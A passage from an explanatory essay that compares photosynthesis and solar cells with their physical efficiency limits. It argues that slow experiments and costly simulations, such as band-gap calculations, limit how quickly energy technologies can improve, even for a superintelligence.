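Photosynthesis is much further from its physical limit. Plants such as wheat and rice could in theory store at most about 4.6% of the energy in sunlight, and maize about 6%. Crops in the field usually store much less. About half of the energy in sunlight is in colours that plants can't use, and in wheat and rice, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide often captures oxygen instead, which wastes energy. The best tandem solar cell converts 35.5%, and the limit for any device is 93.3%. The comparison is not quite fair, because a leaf also stores its energy as sugar, repairs itself and grows from a seed. Natural selection favours plants that leave more offspring, which aren't necessarily the most energy-efficient ones, and many plants run short of water or nutrients before they run short of light.

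People have begun to improve on this design. In 2019 American researchers reported giving tobacco plants a shorter chemical route for dealing with the oxygen mistake. In field trials, the best plants produced about 40% more plant matter than ordinary ones. That is a large gain for a crop, but it closes very little of the gap between a leaf and the physical limit.

### Whether experiments hold design back

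Many engineers would object that experiments and costly simulations delay better machines far more than a shortage of ideas does. In optics, the equations governing light are known exactly, and computers can solve them well enough to replace most experiments. AlphaEvolve can score a new program by running it. Few designs in energy engineering can be tested this easily.

Take the band gap of a new material for solar cells. In principle, it follows from a single equation, Schrödinger's. But even with only ten grid points in each direction, describing the 28 electrons in one unit of table salt takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore use approximations. A fast and popular one often makes band gaps too small by half or more. A more accurate one, called GW, was still wrong by 7% for calcium oxide and 11% for zinc oxide in a 2006 comparison.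 The work grows with roughly the cube of the number of electrons in the fast method and the fourth power in GW. If 100 electrons take a supercomputer one minute with the fast method and 100 minutes with GW, larger calculations take:

| Electrons | Fast method | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

A computer a million times faster could do the last calculation in a week, but it would still need about 190 years for a calculation with 100,000 electrons. A superintelligence might find better approximations, and quantum computers may eventually help, but nobody knows how accurate a fast method can be.

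Designers often don't need very accurate calculations, though. For example, a band gap 6% above the ideal lowers the Shockley–Queisser limit by only half a percentage point. Researchers can screen thousands of candidate materials with rough calculations and make only the most promising ones. But calculations for a perfect crystal don't show which impurities a real sample will contain or how it will age on a roof, so researchers still have to make the material and test it.

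Untuned software is quick to test and has plenty of room for improvement, so its large gains can't show which matters more. Other cases help to separate the two. The resonator was just as quick to test, but it was already within 8.7% of the best possible score, so faster tests could not have improved it much. Photosynthesis has a lot of room for improvement, but each test takes months.

The objection therefore seems right about how quickly machines that depend on new materials, chemistry or living things can improve, but it has much less bearing on how good they can eventually become. A superintelligence could run many more experiments at once. With enough land, it could have grown a thousand variants of the tobacco side by side, but each plant would still have needed a season in the field.
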